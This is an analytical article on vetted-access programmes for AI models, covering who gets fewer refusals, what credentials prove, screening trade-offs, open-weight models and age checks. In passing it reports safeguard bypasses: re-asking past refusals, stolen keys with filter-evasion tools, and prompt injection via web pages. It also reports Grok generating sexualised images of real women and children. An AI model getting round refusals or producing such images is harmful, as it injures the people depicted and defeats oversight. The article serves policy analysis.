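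The programme matters because Fable's safeguards have inconvenienced honest scientists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it redirected some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic answered in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a broad filter had let it release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. It has since rewritten the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. Some scientists can also get exemptions by other routes. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered possible exemptions to projects likely to run into the biology filters.

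OpenAI announced a special-access programme for life-science research with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to that model's system card, the programme gives vetted customers in fields such as biodefence fuller answers to questions that have both helpful and harmful uses. OpenAI still blocks help with making weapons.

### Discretion, surveillance and exclusion

Each of these programmes lets a private company decide who may use an important tool. The three main objections concern how the company decides, what it sees after granting access, and whom it leaves out.

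#### Who decides

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic's earlier October article lists reasons for rejection that have little to do with an organisation's competence. One is having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. Another is the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, so a well-qualified firm could be turned down because of the country it works in.

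Some of these judgements are reasonable, since a firm's certificates don't protect the model if its government can order the firm to share it. But applicants will find them hard to predict or contest. The US government also takes part in reviews for Specialized Access. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 under an export-control order, then restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

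OpenAI presents its approach as an answer to this objection. In April, it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automation. Identity checks fit that description. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires a judgement much like Anthropic's. If the rules were fully objective, however, an attacker could read them and prepare an application that satisfied each one.

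#### What the provider sees

A security team's conversations with a model may describe weaknesses the team has not yet fixed. If the provider stores these conversations, someone who broke into its systems could learn how to attack many of its customers. Individuals also have to hand over identity documents to do work they could previously do anonymously.

Both companies treat monitoring as a condition of weaker safeguards. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider stores no conversations. Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep it for internal use. It is also preparing a system that automatically monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would reduce the risk of keeping all the data in one place, but the system is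 not yet generally available.

#### Independent researchers

Individuals can reach only the lowest tier at either company. At Anthropic, a testing firm can offer a single recent credit in the CVE catalogue as its proof for Red Team Access, while an independent researcher with 20 credits cannot apply at all. The researcher could register a company, but that would not make them more skilled or honest.

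A better argument for the restriction is that an organisation can separate duties, check its staff's backgrounds and control their devices, whereas a person working alone has no colleague to notice misuse. Even so, independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies repair, and OpenAI's newer rules put them at a growing disadvantage. An individual with Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but no reduction on any GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 model in the table above. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can currently apply for that exception.

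Cost is a further barrier, since access to all these programmes requires a paid plan or a business account. The LessWrong post *Mythos the rise of AGI* argues that biology should not be limited to companies that can pay for it, though it offers no evidence for its suspicions about Anthropic's motives.

The companies respond mainly by offering credits and finished results. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* says defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and lets business customers scan their code with Mythos but not prompt it. These offers help people who need their software repaired, but do less for a researcher who wants to investigate a new kind of attack, which requires direct access to the model.

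### Which requirements provide evidence

An on-screen warning leaves everything about the user as an assumption. The access programmes turn some of those assumptions into goals backed by evidence, but for others, applicants only have to *attest*, or formally state, that they are true.

| Requirement | Assumption about the user | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID or company registration | The applicant is who they claim to be | Evidence from a government document or registry |
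| Accreditation, certificate or CVE credit | The applicant has relevant skill or standing | Evidence from a third party |
| Redacted test report | The applicant does this kind of work | Evidence that the applicant supplies, with details missing |
| Physical security key for individuals (OpenAI) | Nobody else can log in | OpenAI checks the key during setup |
| Limits on users and API keys (Anthropic) | Only a small group has access | Anthropic's software enforces the limits |
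| Background checks, controlled devices and network limits (Anthropic) | The organisation's staff are trustworthy and its systems are secure | Attestation |
| Approval of each test by someone with authority (Anthropic) | The attack is lawful | Attestation |
| Agreement to the usage policy | The user does not intend harm | A promise, with monitoring afterwards |

A developer can check the same requirement directly for some users and rely on attestation for others. In May, OpenAI required individuals to turn on its advanced account security, but allowed organisations to attest that their logins resisted phishing. The security may be equally good, but OpenAI has direct evidence only for the individuals.

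The programmes resemble the steering supplier's condition in several ways. The provider knows who receives access, specifies fairly precisely what information it requires, and reviews at least some of it before use. A change can also require a new review, since each new service for customers needs its own approval. However, the reviewer is less independent than a car's safety assessor because Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from the customers they approve. The US government provides an outside view through its part in Specialized Access, but only for the highest tier.

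Attestation is still a stronger safeguard than a click on Confirm, because a named administrator makes the statement on behalf of an organisation that could lose its access if the statement proves false. This gives an honest but careless company a good reason to put its controls in order, though it does much less to deter an applicant who planned to lie from the start.

The last two rows have the weakest support, and they cover the facts that determine whether breaking into a system is a service or a crime. Anthropic could strengthen one of them. It already asks applicants who link a cloud account to run a command that shows they administer it. A similar check could show that a red team controls the system it wants to attack, or that a client who controls it has agreed to the test. Anthropic would then have evidence instead of a promise, though the check would slow testers down and would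 not suit research on software that thousands of strangers run.

There is no such check for intentions. A criminal with a genuine certificate and a registered company can fill in the rows about identity and skill truthfully and lie only about the purpose. After approval, the provider depends on monitoring to notice what the user is doing.

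## What a credential establishes about a user

A certificate, a photo ID and an employer's name are evidence of different things, but the word "qualified" can cover all of them. If a penetration tester asks a model to help her break into a bank's payroll server, someone who calls her a qualified user could mean any of six things.

| Meaning | In the tester's case | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
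| Identity | She is the person named on the account | Photo ID compared with a live selfie |
| Competence | She knows which tests could crash the server | Certificates and past work |
| Diligence | She reads the model's code before running it | Samples of her work |
| Authority over the target | The bank has agreed to this test | Confirmation from the bank |
| Good intent | She will report the flaws she finds, and won't sell them | None in advance, only her conduct later |
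| Sole control of the account | Nobody else can log in as her | A physical security key |

These properties also last for different lengths of time. Her identity and competence will be much the same in six months. Her authority ends with the contract, and she could lose control of the account in an afternoon.

### Identity

An identity check links an account to a person. It does not predict how that person will behave, but most other checks depend on it. A certificate is not evidence of a user's qualifications if it belongs to someone else. Knowing who the user is also makes a ban more effective, because the provider can recognise the same person under a new email address, and it lets the provider give the police a name.

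How much a credential check proves depends on what the applicant must provide. OpenEvidence, an American AI service that answers clinical questions, has reserved full access for health professionals and asked US doctors for their National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number used in medical billing. Anyone can look these numbers up in a public registry. A valid number proves that a particular doctor exists, but a service that asked for nothing else could not tell whether the user was that doctor. It is much harder to fake a live selfie that is checked against a passport.

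Being identifiable deters people who have something to lose, but it does little to deter someone who uses a stolen passport or is in a country that will not prosecute.

### Competence

Lack of skill makes honest users more likely to cause harm by accident, but it also limits what attackers can do. Providers used to benefit from that limit, because someone who got attack code from a model still had to aim it at a target, fix it when it failed, and find a way from the first computer to the rest of the network. A model that can do all this by itself removes the limit.

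The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network with no human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as better protected than its earlier ones, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

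| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which is the part of the job that used to need an expert.

The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public could not expect the same result from the ordinary product. The test is more relevant to people in the upper access tiers, whose models refuse less.

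A penetration-testing certificate used to indicate roughly how much damage its holder could do. It is a much weaker guide for providers if a novice can have the model do the work for $168. The certificate still helps prevent accidents, because someone has to know when a test would take down a hospital's live system. Earning one also takes study and money, which will deter a casual troublemaker more than a determined criminal.

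A firm can also get access for many people when only a few of them hold certificates. In Anthropic's middle tier, a small testing firm needs two certified testers and can have up to 75 users. The firm may add only members of the team named in its application, who must meet the security requirements but do not each need a certificate.

### Diligence

Lawyers are a good test of whether qualified people check their work. They have passed exams, have a duty not to mislead the court, and can lose their licences. The check can be as simple as looking up whether a case exists.

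In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that mention such material, and by 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers' share is higher in the United States, at about 40% of the 1,058 cases recorded there by the start of June (UNC Law Library, 2026, *Handling Hallucinations*).

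These figures count only the errors that courts noticed. Nobody knows how many filings by lawyers or laypeople relied on AI, so the figures cannot show which group is more careful or how often either makes errors. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Still, hundreds of lawyers skipped a basic check despite their training and the risk of punishment, years after the Manhattan case had made the danger widely known.

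The number of cases Charlotin logs each quarter is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, better software has reduced the problem more than lawyers' care has.

Software can do only part of this work, however. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find, but it does not check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Hicks also describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to concede. Because these mistakes look like ordinary legal writing, it takes a careful reader to catch them,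 and a court is less likely to notice that nobody read the filing carefully.

#### Doctors given faulty advice

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong, so they can measure things that court records cannot show. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

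The physicians who got the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse than the others, though any credential check would have admitted both groups. In their 2025 preprint of the trial, Qazi and colleagues report average scores of 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

The trial was small, and nobody's health depended on the answers. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect among radiologists and also shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

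| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted bad advice about twice as well as the others but still went wrong more than half the time. The product was fictitious, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not error rates in a real clinic. Still, judging by these figures, a provider could get some protection from requiring long experience, but very little from requiring only a licence.

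A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

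The improvement came from the product, since both groups had the same kind of training. A warning about a specific answer gives a doctor a reason to check that answer again, which a general notice about qualified users does not. But the traffic light would fail if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

#### An American exemption that depends on the reader

US law gives considerable weight to a professional's ability to check a computer's advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so it escapes the FDA's device rules. The software has to meet four conditions:

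- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads mammograms does not qualify under the first condition, and neither would a commercial version of AortaGeomRecon. A program that advises patients directly does not qualify under the third.

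The fourth condition is about what the professional is able to do, so a developer can meet it by showing the sources and reasoning behind each recommendation, whether or not any doctor reads them. The exemption makes sense if most doctors do read them, but the trials give reason to doubt that they do so reliably. In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the FDA warned of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, especially when they are short of time.

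A provider or employer that wants evidence of diligence has to look at the work itself, for instance by planting errors, as these researchers did.

### Authority over the target

A security tester's authority comes from a particular client for a particular job. It may cover a bank's payroll server this week and nothing next week, so no lasting credential can show what the tester is currently allowed to test.

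OpenAI acknowledged the gap in May 2026, when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm approval, but this doesn't close the gap because they confirm it when they apply, as a promise about tests that haven't been planned yet.

A technical check could do better by asking the user to place a code on the target server, as website owners do to prove that they control a site. This would stop someone who names a stranger's server. But the check shows only that the user controls the server, not that they have legal authority over it, so it would not stop an attacker who has already broken into one of a company's machines, can place the code there, and wants help with the rest.

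Even honest people can be wrong about whether they have legal authorisation. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two penetration testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security, but the county, which owned the building, objected that the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The two men were competent, meant well and had a letter from their client, but a model provider could not have settled the dispute by reviewing that letter.

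### Good intent

No credential certifies that a user has good intentions, so providers infer them from other facts, such as a steady job in security. This inference can be badly wrong.

In late 2025, US prosecutors' charges against two security professionals became public. Ryan Goldberg had managed incident response at Sygnia, a firm that helps companies recover from attacks. Kevin Martin had worked at DigitalMint, negotiating with criminals on behalf of victims of *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. CyberScoop reports that they held these jobs while carrying out their own ransomware attacks in 2023. Angelo Martino, another negotiator, worked with them. They used software from the ALPHV BlackCat gang, and the Justice Department says they extorted about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim and divided their share three ways.

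Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. A judge sentenced each of them to four years in prison in spring 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino pleaded guilty in April and received 70 months in July. He had also colluded with attackers, and officials said he helped take more than $75 million from their victims (Holt, 2026, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*).

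Anthropic's lowest security tier is meant to support work that includes responding to attacks. An incident response manager could have put a real name, relevant skills and a respectable employer on an application. A background check might have caught a man with a criminal record, but it cannot catch a first offence. The men's jobs made them look trustworthy, but also made them better at the crime by teaching them how victims respond and how much they will pay.

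The case shows that some credentialled applicants are malicious, but three offenders are too few to show how common such people are, and most security staff are presumably honest. Attackers without credentials have also posed as security staff to get help from AI models.

A provider learns more about intent once people start using the model. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it assesses as higher risk and monitors more of what those users do. Their conduct is useful evidence because an applicant cannot prepare it in advance. But monitoring works best when a user does something no client would order, such as writing a ransom note, and by then the attack may be nearly over.

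### Sole control of the account

A provider checks a person, but requests come from an account, which a thief may be using.

Many logins and keys are exposed to thieves. The security company Group-IB reported in 2023 that, within a year, it had found more than 100,000 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins. GitGuardian, which scans public code, counted about 23.8 million passwords and keys newly exposed on GitHub in 2024. It also found that 70% of those exposed in 2022 still worked. GitGuardian's figures cover all kinds of online services, and few of the accounts would have had special access to anything.

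Stolen keys have already led to misuse of AI models. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using keys taken from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft, the group built tools to get around the safety filters and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities. Even if all the customers were who they claimed to be, other people could still use their stolen keys.

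Software can test this property more directly than the other five. A physical security key defeats fake login pages, but it gives less protection if malware is already running on a computer where the owner has logged in, and none if the owner lends or sells access.

Short-lived keys limit the damage from theft but may not prevent it. A seven-day API key, the longest that Anthropic's lowest tier still accepts, would have 84 hours left on average if a thief took it at a random moment. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to break into the institute's network was 15.4 hours, so a thief with an equally capable model and no safeguards could complete five such attacks in a row before the key expired. Credentials that last an hour would leave much less time.

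### Screening 100,000 applicants

Since no check is perfect, a provider has to choose between letting in some attackers and turning away some honest people. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for special access and 100 of them are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and passes 95% of the honest ones.

malicious users admitted = N × m × (1 − s) = 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 10

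honest users refused = N × (1 − m) × (1 − h) = 100,000 × 0.999 × 0.05 = 4,995

N is the number of applicants, m is the share who are malicious, s is the share of malicious applicants the check stops, and h is the share of honest applicants it passes. The provider admits 94,905 honest users and ten malicious ones.

The check reduces the malicious share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of those admitted. But it also refuses more than 55 honest people for each attacker it stops, so a refusal is weak evidence that an applicant is malicious. The next table varies the assumptions.

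| Change from the example | Malicious users admitted | Honest users refused | Honest users admitted per malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4,995 | 9,490 |
| Passes 99% of honest applicants | 10 | 999 | 9,890 |
| Stops only 50% of malicious applicants | 50 | 4,995 | 1,898 |
| Stops 99% of malicious applicants but passes only 80% of honest ones | 1 | 19,980 | 79,920 |
| 1,000 malicious applicants instead of 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 940 |

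The last row could describe a model that becomes famous for its hacking ability and attracts more criminals. Ten times as many criminals pass the check, even though it works as well as before.

#### Who gets through

The 90% figure is a single rate for all attackers, but a credential check mostly catches people who have no credentials. Suppose that 80 of the 100 malicious applicants are impostors and 20 are real professionals. If the check stops 95% of the impostors and 5% of the professionals, it admits four impostors and 19 professionals, so more than four in five of the 23 people admitted are professionals. Stricter demands for certificates would stop some of the four impostors but none of the 19 professionals.

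Anthropic allows people to reapply after seven days, which gives both attackers and honest applicants more chances. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance each time, ten attempts over nine weeks would give a 65% chance of getting in, and about 65 of the 100 attackers would succeed. One further attempt by each honest person refused would cut the number of refusals from 4,995 to about 250. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who lacks a certificate this week will probably lack it next week, and a provider that has checked identities can recognise a person who keeps reapplying with a different story. Recognising these people is one of the better reasons to check identity, even though the check can't establish intent.

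Stolen accounts could matter more than either. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the 94,905 accounts held by honest users in a year, they would gain about 95 accounts, over nine times as many as the attackers obtained by applying. A provider in that position would do more good by requiring security keys than by studying applications more closely.

#### Whether the programme is worth it

People whom the provider refuses can still use the ordinary model. The programme's cost is therefore the *extra* harm that the admitted attackers do with special access. If d is the average benefit from giving access to an honest user, u the harm an attacker would do with the ordinary model, and v the harm the same attacker would do with special access, the net benefit in the first example is:

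94,905 × d − 10 × (v − u)

The programme is worthwhile as long as one attacker's extra harm is less than about 9,490 times the benefit from one honest user. Including the 95 stolen accounts lowers that limit to about 900. Access that helps people find ordinary software flaws may well meet this condition. The harm may exceed the limit if access could help someone shut down a power grid, which is a good argument for keeping the highest tier very small.

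In practice the provider knows N and can only estimate the rest. It can roughly estimate h from refused applicants who later prove their case, though some honest people will give up. It can estimate s by sending in fake applications, but only for the tricks its testers think of. The malicious share is harder to estimate because the provider can count only the attackers it catches, and the same is true of stolen accounts. For v, the AI Security Institute's test shows what a model can do without safeguards, but not how many people would use it that way, against whom, or how well those targets would defend themselves.

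## Users who cannot be credentialled

Access programmes can check only the people who apply to them. Most people who use AI never apply, and in many cases an application could not help. Some run models that no company controls, and others want help with tasks that belong to no profession. The largest services have too many users to vet. Sometimes the requests come from a program acting for someone the provider does not know.

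### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines. They need no account with the developer, so nobody can ask them for a certificate.

The Chinese company Z.ai briefly limited its new model, GLM-5.3, to vetted users before releasing it openly. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones.

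Z.ai justified opening up GLM-5.3 by arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams and developers of open-source software, the journalists Baptista and Chen report. Independent researchers, whom Anthropic and OpenAI confine to their lowest tiers, can use the model without asking permission.

#### Which safeguards survive a download

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Most such measures depend on the developer controlling access, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

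| Measure | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Apply to every request | Remain until someone trains them away |
| Screening of requests | The developer decides what to block | Whoever runs the copy decides |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can see misuse and close the account | The developer sees nothing and has no account to close |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Nobody can recall the copies |

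Trained refusals are therefore the only safeguard in the table that comes with the weights, and the evidence that they work is poor. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but testers without that interest got similar results with other open models. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

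#### What a licence clause can do

A developer can still attach conditions to a download, but most do not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face. They found that 21.2% came with a usage policy. About 61% had a standard permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which does not restrict what people use the model for.

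Some developers publish a usage policy but release their models under a permissive licence. Alibaba does this with most of its Qwen models, which it releases under Apache 2.0 without mentioning the policy on their pages. Chae and colleagues argue that the rights granted by the Apache licence are too broad to leave any legal room for the policy. Many users will also never have seen the policy, and American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that people had no notice of.

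Suppose a developer avoids these mistakes, writes a ban on fraud into the licence itself, and makes every downloader accept it. The effect depends on who has the copy:

- **A company that builds a product on the model** has lawyers, assets and a reputation. It will probably obey the clause, and the developer can find it if it doesn't.
- **Someone who gets the model from that company** may never have agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms bind, at most, the people who deal with the developer. A licence can normally reach further because it rests on copyright, but they doubt that anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights.
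- **A criminal who clicks "accept"** has broken a promise, but the developer has no way of noticing.

Restrictive clauses also disappear as models spread. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) traced models into the applications that use them and found that 35.5% of these moves replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift towards permissive terms as developers adapt one another's models, and concluded that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of being sued.

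That fear has had little basis. Licences for open image generators almost always prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, but people have used these models to make such images in large numbers. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued over it. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of websites that offered the images, but under California law. Honest companies can learn from a licence clause what the developer considers acceptable, and *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) recommends treating such licences as a way to establish norms rather than as binding contracts.

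#### How far ahead the closed models are

A credential check on a closed model matters most while no open model can do the same work. Raschka (2026) measured that period in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. The research group Epoch AI made a similar measurement for cybersecurity alone, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

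| Measured by | Date | Ability | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Ergo (Amazon, the leading American model) | 177 days |
| Barry | 16 October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |

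The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's figure comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has since widened. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated that model as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier.

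By these estimates, refusing an attacker access to the best closed model delays their access to equivalent hacking ability by roughly half a year, averaged over many tasks. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 at confirming flaws in source code, by 84.5% to 83.8%. It scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at attacking hardened software, so an attacker who needed that skill would have to wait longer.

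### Harms with no profession behind them

A provider can exempt honest penetration testers and virologists from its safeguards. Fraud, harassment and making sexual images of real people have no honest practitioners, and nobody issues licences for them, so a provider can't ask for a licence to tell good users from bad.

For some of these harms, the provider doesn't need to tell honest users from malicious ones. A request to undress a stranger in a photograph is harmful whoever sends it, so the provider can refuse all such requests and inconvenience almost nobody. Fraud is harder to handle because, as Henderson and Lemley note, a fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one. The provider can't refuse to write all requests for payment, since small businesses need to send them, so it has to look for other signs of fraud, such as one account writing to thousands of strangers under different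 names.

#### The Grok images

The sexual images that people made with Grok in early 2026 belong to the easier kind. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it simple for users to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users began replying to women's photographs by telling Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

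xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X promised to remove such material, suspend the accounts and work with the police. This put the responsibility on users, and a user who typed such an instruction certainly deserved blame. But Grok had made each image and X had published it. Punishing the user afterwards did not take the picture back from everyone who had seen it.

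On 9 January X limited Grok's image features on the network to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered them for free. A payment card is a weak identity check that makes users easier to trace, which may have deterred some people. But it could not make anyone qualified, because no qualification entitles a person to undress a stranger in an image. The British prime minister's office said the change merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

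Five days later X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. X could have imposed this restriction from the start. In February, however, Reuters reported that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when reporters told it that the subject had not agreed.

Regulators concentrated on the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. California's attorney general opened an inquiry that week, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The British and European laws require the platform to assess and reduce such risks itself, whatever its users have promised.

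### More than a billion users

The biggest chatbots have more than a billion users, and many are children. No provider could vet each user the way it vets a red team. At most, it can check one or two simple facts about each, and lawmakers most often ask about age.

A provider can check a user's age by asking for a government ID, estimating it from a selfie, or inferring it from how the person uses the service. OpenAI introduced the last method for ChatGPT in January 2026, and lets adults mistaken for teenagers prove their age. Unlike the parental-consent term OpenAI cited in the *Raine* case, this method gives it some evidence of who is a minor.

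An ID check shows that a document belonging to an adult was present when the account was set up. It does not show who is typing a month later on the family computer. Estimates don't need a document, but they make mistakes, and the mistakes lead back to documents. Take a service with 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and suppose its estimates catch 95% of the minors and wrongly flag 2% of the adults:

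minors missed = 100 million × 0.05 = 5 million

adults wrongly flagged = 900 million × 0.02 = 18 million

At these rates, which are invented to illustrate the scale, the service would still treat five million children as adults. If all the flagged adults appealed with a passport or driving licence, the service would also have to handle 18 million identity documents, which its method was supposed to avoid collecting.

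Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, describes how hackers broke into a contractor of the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 government IDs. Users had submitted them to appeal against estimates that they might be under age. In September 2026 a criminal service advertised 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences, reportedly traced to the company IDScan.net. That company mostly checks IDs in shops and other physical places, and nobody has tied the breach to age-check laws, so it shows the danger of storing documents more than that of checking age online. Kolas adds that, unlike a stolen licence, stolen face data cannot be replaced.

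With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a phone can prove to a website that its owner is over 18 without disclosing a name or birth date. The European Union has built an app that does this. The owner still has to show an ID or similar credential, but when setting up the app rather than when visiting the website. A security consultant also claimed to have broken a public version of the app in under two minutes. Kolas's article is an opinion piece against age-verification laws and says little about the children they might protect, but his examples are good evidence that age verification reduces privacy.

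Age checks are more useful for protecting users than for stopping attackers. When a user is known to be 14, a service can respond differently to messages about suicide, but an age check won't stop a 35-year-old fraudster, who can pass it without lying.

### Agents and resellers

Even when a provider has checked a customer, an AI agent may be writing the customer's requests. The agent can work for hours on a task its owner described in one sentence, visiting websites and sending messages. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, says this exposes a gap between identity and authority. If an agent carried a digital certificate naming its owner, a bank that received a payment order from it would know whose agent it was, but not whether the owner wanted that payment.

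An agent's owner may also be innocent of its misuse. An agent that reads a web page can mistake text on it for instructions, so a stranger who never had an account can steer the agent of someone who passed every check. Identity companies are working on systems in which a person approves important actions. Such approval can prevent this only if the person checks what they approve, and even trained professionals do not always do that.

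When a software firm builds a product on a provider's model, such as a tutoring app, the provider can check the firm but does not know the pupils or other people who use the product. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict such third-party products in their cybersecurity programmes, but they cannot restrict every ordinary app in the same way without giving up most of their business customers.

Resellers are the extreme case because they pass on the model itself. A reseller buys access in bulk and forwards its customers' requests through its own account, so the provider sees a single customer with an odd mix of interests. Closing that account cuts off the reseller's honest customers too, while the attacker moves to another reseller. With an open-weight model, a reseller doesn't need an account because it can run its own copy.

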